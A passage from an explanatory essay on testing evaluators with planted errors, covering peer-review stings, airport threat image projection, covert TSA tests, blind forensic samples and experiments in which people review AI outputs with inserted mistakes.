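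Because one or two serious errors can get a paper rejected, the number of errors in each item strongly affects how good the evaluators look. A reader with a 30% chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, will catch at least one of nine errors 96% of the time. An insurance letter with one wrong refund is therefore a much harder test than a paper with nine major flaws, even if each flaw is equally easy to see. Boudreau suggests that Baxt could have varied the number of errors and included a version with none, which would have shown how rejection depends on them.

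### What training changed

The *BMJ* papers came from a trial of whether training helps referees. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, gave one group a day of teaching, sent a second group a package to study at home, and left a third untrained. All the referees reviewed one paper before the training, a second paper two to three months after it, and a third about six months later.

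| | Studied at home | Taught in person | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Training helped referees find about one more error in the second paper. In the third, the trained groups still found slightly more, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how well each referee had done at the start. The effect on recommendations lasted longer. For the third paper, 91% of the referees who had studied at home recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained referees.

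All three papers deserved rejection, so this may be an improvement, but it may also mean only that training made the referees stricter. The trial included no sound paper that could help distinguish the two. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this trial with three others in a meta-analysis covering 616 referees. Overall, training did not improve the quality of the referees' reports, although the trials differed and the estimate is imprecise.

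### Errors noticed but not reported

All these counts come from written reviews, and a referee may notice more than she writes down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the editors that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list for the authors, but they never asked. She had reached the right decision and saved herself time, but the researchers could have credited her with at most three of the eight errors.

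Early stopping could also hide part of a congeniality effect. If referees who dislike a conclusion stop as soon as they have enough to reject the paper, they report fewer errors than they would have found, and the gap between the two versions shrinks. Referees who pad a rejection with every complaint they can think of widen the gap. Using a form to ask every referee about each part of the methods would reduce both problems, but it would also tell them where to look.

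### How closely the tests resembled ordinary reviewing

Referees might try harder if they know that someone is testing them. The orthopaedic referees knew that they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but it was not labelled as one. Schroter and colleagues told their referees that the papers were part of a study.

Godlee and colleagues could check whether knowing about the study affected reviewers, because one of their five groups didn't know about it. That group differed from another only in this respect, and there was no significant difference in how many weaknesses the two groups found. This is mildly reassuring about declared tests. But Boudreau puts the unaware group at roughly 60 invitations, or about 30 reviews at the overall response rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

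If a planted manuscript is an altered version of a real paper, referees may find the original, as some of the *BMJ* referees did when they searched the literature. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of them then assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that the papers had been deliberately corrupted and looked harder for errors. An invented paper has no original to find, but researchers have to make up convincing data for it.

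Testers also tend to send one paper to a journal's whole list of referees, whereas an editor would pick two or three specialists. Boudreau doubts that more than 200 emergency physicians all knew enough about migraine to judge Baxt's trial well. Referees' lack of expertise may partly explain the low detection rates. The *BMJ* team tried to avoid this problem by choosing trials of medical records and communication, which concern doctors in every field.

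Relying on volunteers may make referees look better than they are. Only 48% of the *BMJ* referees the researchers assessed were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 among those who continued, and had recommended rejection less often (58% against 70%). The average rose from 2.58 in the first paper to 3.0 in the third, probably in part because weaker referees had dropped out.

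## Planted tests as routine: airport screening and laboratories

The *BMJ* referees could drop out of their test, and the weaker ones tended to, but airport screeners can't opt out of theirs. At many airports, the people who read X-ray images of baggage see planted weapons all year round, and at least one forensic laboratory mixes invented cases with real ones. These routine tests have produced far more data than the academic stings.

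### A weapon projected into a passenger's bag

Airports call their method *threat image projection*, or TIP. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it usually works for cabin baggage. The software occasionally takes an image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item from a library of pre-recorded X-rays and merges it into the X-ray of a passenger's bag at a random position. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns at once whether she has caught a projected item. If she has, the item disappears and she must examine the bag again, because it could also contain a real weapon. If the software projected nothing, staff search the bag. If she lets a projected item through, a message tells her that she missed it.

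Screeners know that the programme exists, but not when a planted threat will appear. The planted threats are never physically present. The system logs every result. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced TIP in 2000, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent as well as record their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle behind TIP to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed in 1964 how to keep radar monitors and industrial inspectors efficient.

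### How many projected weapons screeners catch

Studies of threat image projection (TIP) report that screeners catch about 80% to 90% of projected items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88%.

Cabin screening gives no matching false alarm rate, because the bags are real and nobody has certified them as harmless. Screeners of checked baggage, however, can't see the bag itself, so the system can show them complete pre-recorded images, including some of bags known to be harmless. The images of harmless bags serve the same purpose as the sound control items described earlier.

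One screener's score can also depend on luck, since some images are much easier than others. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected items that 728 screeners saw over four years to calculate the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences in performance. With about 100 items per screener, reliability reached 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%, since there is little difference to measure when almost everyone scores close to 100%. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to roughly sort stronger screeners from weaker ones, but a test with consequences for individuals should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

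Reliability rises with the length of a test in a predictable way. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long,

new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 100 projected items give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 170 to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check more than 13,000 bags to reach the highest standard, 0.9.

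Planted tests recur throughout a shift, so they also show how attention changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position after about 20 minutes.

### Plants that look like plants

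Screeners can sometimes tell that an item is fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport, and they judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the software had pushed a weapon through the heel of a shoe or left a bomb floating at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Others had no technical fault but showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Most of the unrealistic images showed loose items in trays. The screeners judged 65% of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8% of those in which the software had projected the weapon into a bag.

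These screeners had an hour's introduction to such faults and could take their time, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. When asked whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14% of images. However, they could report only what they consciously noticed.

Unrealistic images should be easier to catch, so the researchers expect TIP to overstate how well screeners detect real threats. These images could have raised the hit rate by six percentage points at most. If screeners had caught all 34 unrealistic images in every 100, the remaining 54 hits would have come from 66 realistic images, a hit rate of 82%, compared with 88% overall. A worse danger is that screeners might start looking for signs of projection instead of weapons, and so could miss real guns, which have no such signs. Instant feedback could encourage this by revealing each time which images were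 fake.

TIP scores seem to reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better on these tests. An earlier study found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Even if TIP scores rank screeners correctly, someone who catches 88% of projected weapons may catch far fewer real ones.

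### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

In 2015 ABC News reported that officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at most US airports, had failed to stop undercover testers in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of 4%.

The number is probably right, but it comes from a leak. ABC's sources were officials briefed on the results, and government officials then confirmed the results to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. The results are classified. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, called them "disappointing and troubling" in his testimony to Congress, *TSA* (2015), but gave no figure. He said the tests took place at eight airports, where the newspaper had reported "dozens", and that the testers, whom ABC had called "Red Teams", were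 auditors with no special training.

The gap between 4% and 88% is less alarming than it looks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in 2016 that the testers had carried the items on their bodies. So the screener who reads X-rays of bags had no chance to catch them.

| | Threat image projection | The 2015 covert tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted item | An image of a weapon in a bag | A disabled handgun or fake explosive on a person |
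| What has to work | One screener's reading of an X-ray image | Body scanners, their software, and officers who search passengers |
| Feedback | After each item | After the test |
| Detection rate | About 80% to 90% in published studies | 4% (3 of 70) |

Roth stressed that his auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole, and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. In one test that ABC described, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

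Chance can't explain much of the gap. If the attempts were independent, three catches in 70 attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 12%. But the TSA's records were too incomplete for GAO to report an American TIP score for comparison. Both results could still be accurate if officers screened bags well but searched people badly.

Later covert tests also went poorly. Fortune (2017) cited a source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms weaknesses in officer performance and in equipment but doesn't give a rate. The drop from 96% to 80% may mean screening improved, or that the testers tried something easier to catch.

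### Testers whom the staff recognise

The TSA also runs its own covert tests, about 6,500 a year when GAO examined them. Local staff organised these tests until 2015, when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that their earlier scores had probably been too high. It suspected that the local tests had not been covert. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers the officers wouldn't know. One small airport used new recruits, members of the National Guard and FBI staff.

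The TSA then had a local team and a headquarters team run the same test scenarios. In 2019, GAO compared the two teams' results across more than 15,000 tests. In each of three six-month periods, officers at passenger checkpoints caught fewer items when headquarters ran the test. For checked baggage, the two teams' results were close enough to meet the TSA's standard. This pattern is consistent with checkpoint officers recognising the tests, because officers who screen checked baggage don't usually see the passenger.

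GAO's auditors also found ways that screeners could recognize a test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, an officer said staff often knew about a test because the same bag was used every time. Recognition may not explain the whole difference, because about 80 local teams assembled their own fake devices and bags, and some may have made theirs easier to detect. The size of the difference is classified.

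The TSA's testers had to attribute each officer's failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or giving a procedure too little importance. These records could in principle help separate officers who couldn't spot a threat from those who skipped a step they understood. But the headquarters testers GAO observed chose the same cause in most cases, and said they did so by default after ruling out the other two. A separate evaluation found that testers were unsure what the categories meant.

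### Why people miss rare targets

TIP has another purpose besides measurement. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people often miss things they rarely encounter.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment. Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background and reported whether it was there. The researchers varied how often the tool was present.

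| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, volunteers also gave up searching sooner.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues used simulated baggage to study why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People's sensitivity, *d′*, stayed about the same, so they could still tell a weapon from a hairdryer. Their criterion shifted, which means they needed more evidence before they reported a weapon. If the same explanation holds for the 2005 experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that volunteers shifted their criterion by nearly one standard deviation.

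A sensible evaluator would also become more lenient when flaws are rarer, but a screener should stay strict because missing a bomb is so much worse than searching a harmless bag.

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making people stricter, and most failed. They succeeded with a short burst of images in which targets were common and people received feedback on every answer. People kept to the better criterion afterwards, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

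*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe and others, 2013) reports a later experiment with 125 newly trained TSA officers. The officers first searched three sets of simulated bags, without feedback, in which no more than 5% of bags contained a threat. In the fourth set, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers received feedback after each bag. Threats were rare again in the fifth set, but the officers caught more of them than in the first three. Some of this gain could be due to practice, since the set with frequent threats always came fourth.

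The psychologists Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed in 2007 that many of these misses were motor errors. Someone who answers "no" hundreds of times in a row may press the button before she has taken in what she saw. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, participants no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. Wolfe's group then offered the same option in a search of simulated baggage, and people still missed a larger share of the rare targets. An "undo" button could therefore help a reviewer fix some hasty answers, but not the errors she makes because she stopped looking before she saw the target.

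If these results carry over to airports, planting fake weapons often enough to measure screeners' performance can also improve it. A screener who sees a fake weapon in about one bag in 35 has more reason to keep looking than one who sees almost none. As with the insurance letters, this improvement would distort a one-off audit, but it matters less in a permanent programme, where the plants are part of ordinary work.

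The benefit lasts only while the programme runs. When some US airports installed new X-ray machines, software problems forced the TSA to switch TIP off for long periods, according to GAO's 2016 report. Those airports lost the measurements and perhaps some of their screeners' vigilance. To show that TIP itself helps screeners catch real weapons, researchers would need to compare covert tests at similar airports with and without it. The covert tests that Buser and colleagues compared all took place at one airport that used TIP.

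### Blind and declared tests in laboratories

Laboratories have long analysed test samples, but they usually know which samples are tests. US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples without being told the correct results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites this rule as a precedent for testing reviewers at AI companies. The laboratory doesn't know the answer, but it can see that the sample is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) points out that the same is true of the tests forensic laboratories take to keep their accreditation.

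A declared test shows how well a laboratory performs when it is trying to pass. In 1985 Hugh Hansen, Samuel Caudill and Joe Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control published a study of how laboratories perform on routine work. They sent prepared urine samples through methadone clinics, disguised as patient samples, to 13 laboratories that served 262 clinics. Some laboratories made no errors on samples that contained cocaine, while others got all of them wrong. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Sending each laboratory the same samples twice, once openly and once in disguise, would measure the difference precisely.

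Declared tests also leave out much of a laboratory's work. An analyst may measure a test sample perfectly in a laboratory that mislabels real samples on arrival. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* gives this as a reason for the blind tests that the Houston centre began in 2015. The centre's quality division makes up cases with known answers and submits them like any other evidence.

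To keep these cases secret, the division first studied how real evidence reached each section of the laboratory, so that the planted evidence would look the same. The laboratory also has case managers, who act as intermediaries between the people who request a test and the analysts who carry it out. Analysts who could call the detective directly would soon discover that the detective did not exist. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls the use of case managers a necessary condition for blind testing.

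From 2015 to 2018 the division submitted 973 blind samples, of which the laboratory completed 901. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts identified only 51 of the submitted samples as tests, or about 5%. That rate is low, though analysts may have suspected others without telling anyone. Recording how often analysts mistook real cases for tests would also be useful, because if they did so often, some of the 51 correct identifications could have been lucky guesses.

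The blood alcohol tests covered both kinds of error. Of 317 blind cases submitted by July 2018, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five known amounts. One of these amounts was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual American limit for drivers, where a small error could decide a case. A laboratory that cleared all 89 alcohol-free samples could still have an underlying false alarm rate of about 3%.

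Results from Houston's firearms examiners show why a test should count inconclusive answers as well as right and wrong ones. In 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, the centre recorded no unsatisfactory results. But examiners reported that the evidence was inconclusive for about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. This may be proper caution, but it also lets an examiner avoid errors by not deciding. A reviewer of AI outputs who can pass doubtful items to a supervisor can do the same, so a tester should report those referrals separately.

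### Repetition, feedback and an owner

A sting usually tests each target only once. Buser and colleagues had about 1,650 results per screener, enough to distinguish poor performance from bad luck. Screeners also learn immediately what they missed, whereas most of Bohannon's editors found out from *Science*. Someone is also responsible for acting on screeners' results. In the United States, an officer who fails a covert test can't return to that task without further training.

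Having someone in charge doesn't guarantee that anything changes. The TSA's headquarters issued recommendations after each six-month round of covert tests, but it neither required airports to follow them nor checked whether they had. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no Threat Image Projection (TIP) results. The security scholar Micah Zenko argues in *How Not to Red Team* that ignoring the results of such a test can be far worse than never running it.

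Neither the airports nor the Houston laboratory used these tests to find out whether people are less careful when they like the answer. A screener with a long queue may hope that every bag is harmless, but she hopes this about all of them, so there is no comparison group. A forensic laboratory could test for the effect with matched pairs, giving two analysts the same fingerprints, one with a note that the suspect had confessed and the other with a note that he had an alibi. Houston uses case managers partly to remove such sources of bias. This is probably better for defendants than measuring the bias, but it leaves the congeniality effect unknown.

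## Experiments with planted errors in AI outputs

Airport screeners who miss a projected image of a gun have usually failed to see it, but people who approve a wrong AI output may have seen the problem and trusted the machine more than themselves. This over-reliance is called *automation bias*, and the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

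A high miss rate doesn't prove automation bias, because people might have made the same mistakes without any AI. To test for this bias, researchers can compare people who receive a wrong suggestion with people who receive none. They can also give everyone the same wrong suggestion and tell only half of them that it came from an AI.

### A wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos chose the second method in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of its five answers were right. In one version four answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. They randomly attributed the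 suggested mark to a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

They measured the remaining unfairness as the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
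|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the mark came from an AI, after adjusting for their subject, county and personal characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 marks, or 14%. By either measure, the AI label lowered the student's mark by less than a third of a point out of ten.

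The label made no significant difference to lenient marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the two effects differ significantly when they analyse all the teachers together. If the two estimates in the table were independent, however, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

Much of the unfairness remained under both labels. Even when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, the average gap was nearly half of the original three points. Some of this gap may not be a mistake, since a teacher might give work with one serious error a 7, but moving the fair mark by one point in either direction did not change the main result. The experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, so we don't know how many teachers would have given an 8 unprompted.

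The average gap of 1.5 doesn't show what share of teachers missed the error. Half of them could have kept the 5 while the other half gave an 8, or all of them could have given a 6 or a 7. Because every suggested mark was wrong, the experiment also can't show whether teachers also defer more to an AI when it is right.

Because of the checklist, teachers didn't have to find the error, only act on it. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether people let a visible flaw pass, which is useful because many tests can't distinguish this from missing the flaw. But a short online vignette leaves out much of what makes marking difficult. Teachers judged a single piece of work, the whole survey took about seven minutes, and no real student received the mark. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou pointed out that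 real grading is more complex and involves using AI tools repeatedly. A tired teacher without a checklist might rely on the AI more, while one who had already caught its mistakes might rely on it less.

It is unclear why teachers deferred to harsh AI marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as able and responsible, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

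### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave each person several wrong suggestions and some correct ones. They showed 2,784 American crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and type of emissions, "according to the AI", and participants had to accept or reject it. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in the same task.

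Each participant saw ten tables. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure. The researchers also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and offered half of them a bonus for accuracy.

Participants who had to type in a value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Beck and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that these participants accepted more of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics. In signal detection theory's terms, having to type in a value made people more lenient without making them noticeably worse at telling correct figures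 from wrong ones.

Some participants may have accepted doubtful figures to avoid typing corrections. Others may have looked for the correct value and found that the AI had already given it. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations could have one group judge the outputs and another correct them. That would remove the incentive to accept errors, but it might bring back some of the false alarms.

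The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It was £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants, or 7.5 pence per person on average, on top of a payment of £1.95. The result is weak evidence about whether larger rewards, or the risk of losing a job, would make people check more carefully.

Wrong figures in the first three tables did not make participants stricter either, although a longer run of errors might have. A reviewer who adjusts to the error rate, as in the earlier calculations, should have become stricter after three in a row.

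A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Compared with those who were more favourable, the sceptics caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain why they did better.

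The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on how many figures were wrong. Four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. If only 5% had been wrong, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate would have reduced accuracy 19 times as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate. Sceptics might then have been less accurate than enthusiasts, though they would still have let fewer errors through.

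The Greek teachers had a low opinion of AI and still deferred to its harsh marks. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan. This is compatible with the result from Beck and colleagues, who compared people with different attitudes to AI, whereas the Greek experiment compared the effects of two labels. Sceptics could catch more AI errors than enthusiasts do and still catch fewer than they would in a colleague's work. Neither experiment varied whether the output agreed with the evaluator's own views.

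How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They rejected 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what to count. Only 21% accepted a correct figure from the phone company BlackBerry, because they had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Participants had the rules on every screen, so an auditor who planted only errors that required understanding those rules might wrongly conclude that participants had not been paying attention.

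Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. People who spent more time on the whole task caught more errors, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but they also rejected more correct figures. A manager who assumes that fast approvals are careless would therefore often be wrong.

### Wrong advice for doctors

Crowdworkers have little training and little at stake, so they may not behave like professionals. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with clinically significant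 errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians with access to error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Those with access to flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, and their leading diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate. If the errors affected only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, they lowered those physicians' reasoning scores by about 20 points on average.

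AI-Rx describes the 14 points as the effect of "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. The difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. If physicians without ChatGPT would have scored 78%, for example, then sound advice raised scores by about seven points and flawed advice lowered them by about the same amount. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate these effects.

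An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

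| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did less than three points better than the least experienced when the AI was right, but nearly 26 points better when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases the AI got right would hardly notice this difference in skill. This is a good argument for planting errors, because an overseer's skill matters most when the system fails. Still, the AI's mistakes misled even the most experienced group more than half the time.

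### Programmers and plausible code

Doctors in these experiments made their own diagnoses with advice from an AI. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the AI's output, which is closer to what an overseer does. In their study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 Python programmers looked at *assertions*, lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. A wrong assertion can reject a correct program.

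Kaufman and colleagues used natural errors, selected from assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for earlier research. They chose one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 programs. Each participant judged ten assertions, some correct and some incorrect. One program returns the elements two lists have in common, each listed once. Its incorrect assertion looked reasonable but did not remove repeats from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the program correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error.

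Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their miss rate was therefore 51% and their false alarm rate 26%, which gives a *d′* of about 0.6. They could only weakly tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, and they leaned towards approval. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly four out of five, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the bad approvals. The same was true in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

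In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often compared each part of an assertion with the program's written description. This may explain the misses, because an assertion can mention everything in the description and still handle a repeated number wrongly.

Language models usually explain their code. To test whether such explanations help, Kaufman and colleagues attached accurate comments to some assertions, inaccurate ones to others, and none to the rest. Overall, comments did not make the programmers more accurate. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, yet more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of five, against 3.99).

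A tester who plants an error in an AI output also has to decide whether to change the AI's explanation. If the tester changes a figure but not the explanation, the contradiction makes the error easy to catch. Rewriting the explanation to match may make reviewers more confident in the error, as an AI's own explanation of a natural error might.

### What the participants knew

None of these experiments fully reproduced the position of an overseer who has no particular reason to expect an error.

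| Participants | What counted as a failure | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers | A mark far from the fair one | A checklist showed which answers were right |
| Crowdworkers | Accepting a wrong figure | Each screen asked whether the AI was correct, and one practice example was wrong |
| Physicians | A lower score for their own reasoning | They had taken a course in AI literacy |
| Radiologists | A wrong classification of their own | They believed the AI was a new product, and it began with ten correct suggestions |
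| Programmers | Accepting a wrong assertion | They had to judge whether each assertion was correct |

Only the crowdworkers and the programmers had to accept or reject an output, so only they have miss rates in the usual sense. The crowdworkers missed 18% of the simplest errors and 69% of those that required understanding the rules, while the programmers had a miss rate of 51%. The two groups can't be ranked, because a different choice of errors could have put either one ahead.

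People who have to judge every item and know that some are wrong probably look harder than someone working through a queue. Through an accident of scheduling, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much difference a warning makes. The researchers paid doctors to evaluate GPT-4's answers to 319 difficult multiple-choice medical questions, chosen so that the model was wrong on 80% of them by the official answer key. After 149 questions, they told the doctors that the model got only 20% right.

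One doctor, who answered all the questions, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% afterwards. Nine other doctors, who split the same questions among them, agreed with it 53.7% of the time before the warning and 54.1% afterwards. The first doctor may have needed the warning more, having agreed with the model more often before it. The researchers did not assign the warning at random, so the later questions may also have differed from the earlier ones.

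Even after the warning, the doctors agreed with the model strikingly often, on 57.6% of the questions. If the model was right on 20%, they must have accepted a wrong answer on at least 37.6%, or nearly half of the questions it got wrong. They did so although they could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Either they were badly misled or some of the official answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues found signs of the latter. On 97 questions, neither of the two doctors who answered reached the official answer, and the researchers set those questions aside as unreliable.

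### How testers make a flaw

The crowdworkers' figures were easy to falsify because a tester only had to change a number. Planting errors in longer outputs takes more work. OpenAI developed a method for planting them in code in 2024, while training CriticGPT, a language model that points out bugs in other models' programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the method.

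Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, a step the researchers called "tampering". They wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. They also ran an AI critic on the altered program three times, and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. The explanations later helped people agree on whether a review had found the bug.

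A tampered program might contain signs of tampering, as a gun badly projected into an X-ray image does. McAleese and colleagues checked for such signs by training models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. This was difficult for small models, so the changes were at least not obvious. An auditor could run a similar test by asking a few experienced reviewers to pick out the planted submissions from a mix of planted and real ones.

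OpenAI's researchers compared the inserted bugs with natural ones that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to find. Mahmud, by contrast, found artificial bugs in hardware designs easier to catch than real ones. The two results are compatible, because Mahmud's bugs were simple automatic changes, while OpenAI's contractors were trying to write bugs that a critic would miss. OpenAI's comparison also left out the hardest natural bugs, because it included only those that somebody had caught. Neither the inserted bugs nor the caught ones therefore show how hard the natural errors in ChatGPT's code were to find overall.

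Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Selecting bugs that an AI critic had missed should, if anything, have made the test harder for the AI. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software and the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely have beaten the models of the time.

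*FindTheFlaws* uses several methods to plant errors. For one of its five datasets, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts then made the errors more subtle. The researchers wanted each solution to be able to fool a non-expert with internet access but to contain a clear first error that other experts would agree on. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts. In another dataset, GPT-4 introduced errors into worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. After checking, the researchers kept 95 of 187 problems. In four of those, the flawed solution reached the right answer by coincidence, so a reviewer who checked only the answer would have had no reason to reject it.

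### Checking that the flaw is real

An advantage of code is that bugs can be demonstrated. For the programming problems in *FindTheFlaws*, two programmers independently judged each solution, and anyone who called it wrong had to supply a test that it failed. In 32 of 650 cases, they disagreed with each other or with the researchers, and a computer science lecturer decided. The researchers removed two problems because the result depended on which software ran the program.

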